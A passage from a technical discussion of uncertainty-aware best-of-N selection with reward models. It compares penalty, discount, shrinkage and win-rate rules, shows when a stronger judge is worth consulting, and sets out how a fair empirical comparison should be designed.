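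Yu and colleagues compared caution with three alternatives on GSM8K: soft best-of-N, the chi-squared rule of Huang and colleagues, and a rule that draws a random number of candidates and then takes the best. They report that caution reduced the decline at large N more than the alternatives did, and that combining it with any of them gave about the same stability as caution alone. They plot these results but do not list the numbers. The comparison did not include Best-of-Tails, which sets the amount of randomness for each prompt.

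Another option is to use the uncertainty to decide which outputs deserve a second opinion from a stronger and more expensive judge. A short calculation shows how this differs from a penalty. Let the example pool again be beliefs, and suppose the stronger judge reveals the true reward of one candidate. Without a check, the best choice is A, with an expected reward of 2.0. After checking A, the designer keeps it if its reward is above 1.6 and takes B otherwise:

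expected reward after checking A = 1.6 + 0.4·Φ(0.4/1.5) + 1.5·φ(0.4/1.5) = 2.42

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function and φ is its density. Checking B gives an expected reward of 2.06, and checking C leaves it at 2.00. A is worth checking because its reward is uncertain, though a penalty would reject A for the same reason.

The most uncertain candidate is not always the right one to send to the judge. A candidate with a mean of −3 and the same sigma as A has almost no chance of being the best, and checking it would add less than 0.001. A check is worth making only if it could change the choice. The judge must also make different errors from the original evaluator, because a larger model with the same bias toward long answers would repeat the mistake.

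### What a fair comparison needs

None of these studies compares subtractive, multiplicative and quantile-based rules on the same candidate pools. Coste and colleagues compared three ways to combine an ensemble, Yang and colleagues compared two penalties, and Yu and colleagues varied the size of a single penalty. Houliston and colleagues' earlier comparison of a penalty with a discount was for training, not best-of-N selection.

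A fair test would give every rule the same candidates, scores and uncertainty numbers. It would also give each rule the same freedom to adjust. One way is to multiply the uncertainty s by a constant c and tune c separately for each rule. The mean m and spread tau should come from a separate set of reference outputs, so that no rule depends on the other candidates or on an arbitrary zero. With c = 0, each of the following rules ranks candidates by the plain score. The last column applies them to the example pool, read as scores and error sizes, with m = 0 and tau = 1:

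| Rule | Index | Values of c for which it keeps B |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracted penalty | r − c·s | 0.40 to 1.50 |
| Centred discount | m + (r − m) / (1 + c·s) | 0.29 to 1.76 |
| Shrinkage | m + (r − m)·tau² / (tau² + c²·s²) | 0.36 to 1.60 |
| Win rate, without shrinkage | (r − m) / √(tau² + c²·s²) | 0.55 to 2.64 |

All four keep B if c is between 0.55 and 1.5. Much of the apparent difference between rules could therefore come from how well someone tuned them. The tuning has to use prompts that don't appear in the final test.

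Because the rules often agree, the test also needs many prompts. Suppose two rules differ in correctness on 5% of prompts. With 500 prompts, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about one percentage point. A one-point difference would need 2,000 prompts to be twice its standard error. Generating new outputs for the same prompts is no substitute for adding prompts, because the choice of prompts is also a source of error.

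The most informative control is to shuffle the uncertainty numbers among the candidates for each prompt and apply the same penalty. Subtracting random numbers weakens selection, much as soft best-of-N does, and this alone can raise accuracy if the highest scores are misleading. Only the advantage over the shuffled version shows that the uncertainty identified the right candidates. Shuffling only among outputs of similar length that all have a readable answer would show whether the numbers contain information beyond length and format.

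Results should cover every N from 1 upward, since a rule that wins at N = 512 may lose at N = 16. Coste and colleagues and Yang and colleagues used a shortcut that avoids generating a new pool for each N. They stored a large set of M outputs per prompt and sorted them from worst to best by the index. The output in position i is the winner of a random pool of N with probability

C(i − 1, N − 1) / C(M, N)

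where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With four stored outputs and pools of two, the probabilities from worst to best are 0, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Weighting the true rewards by these probabilities gives the average result over all possible pools. The estimate gets noisier as N approaches M, and at N = M it uses only one output per prompt.

The shortcut fails for any rule whose index depends on the other candidates, such as per-prompt standardization or expected rank. For these, the tester has to draw the pools one by one and recalculate the index in each.
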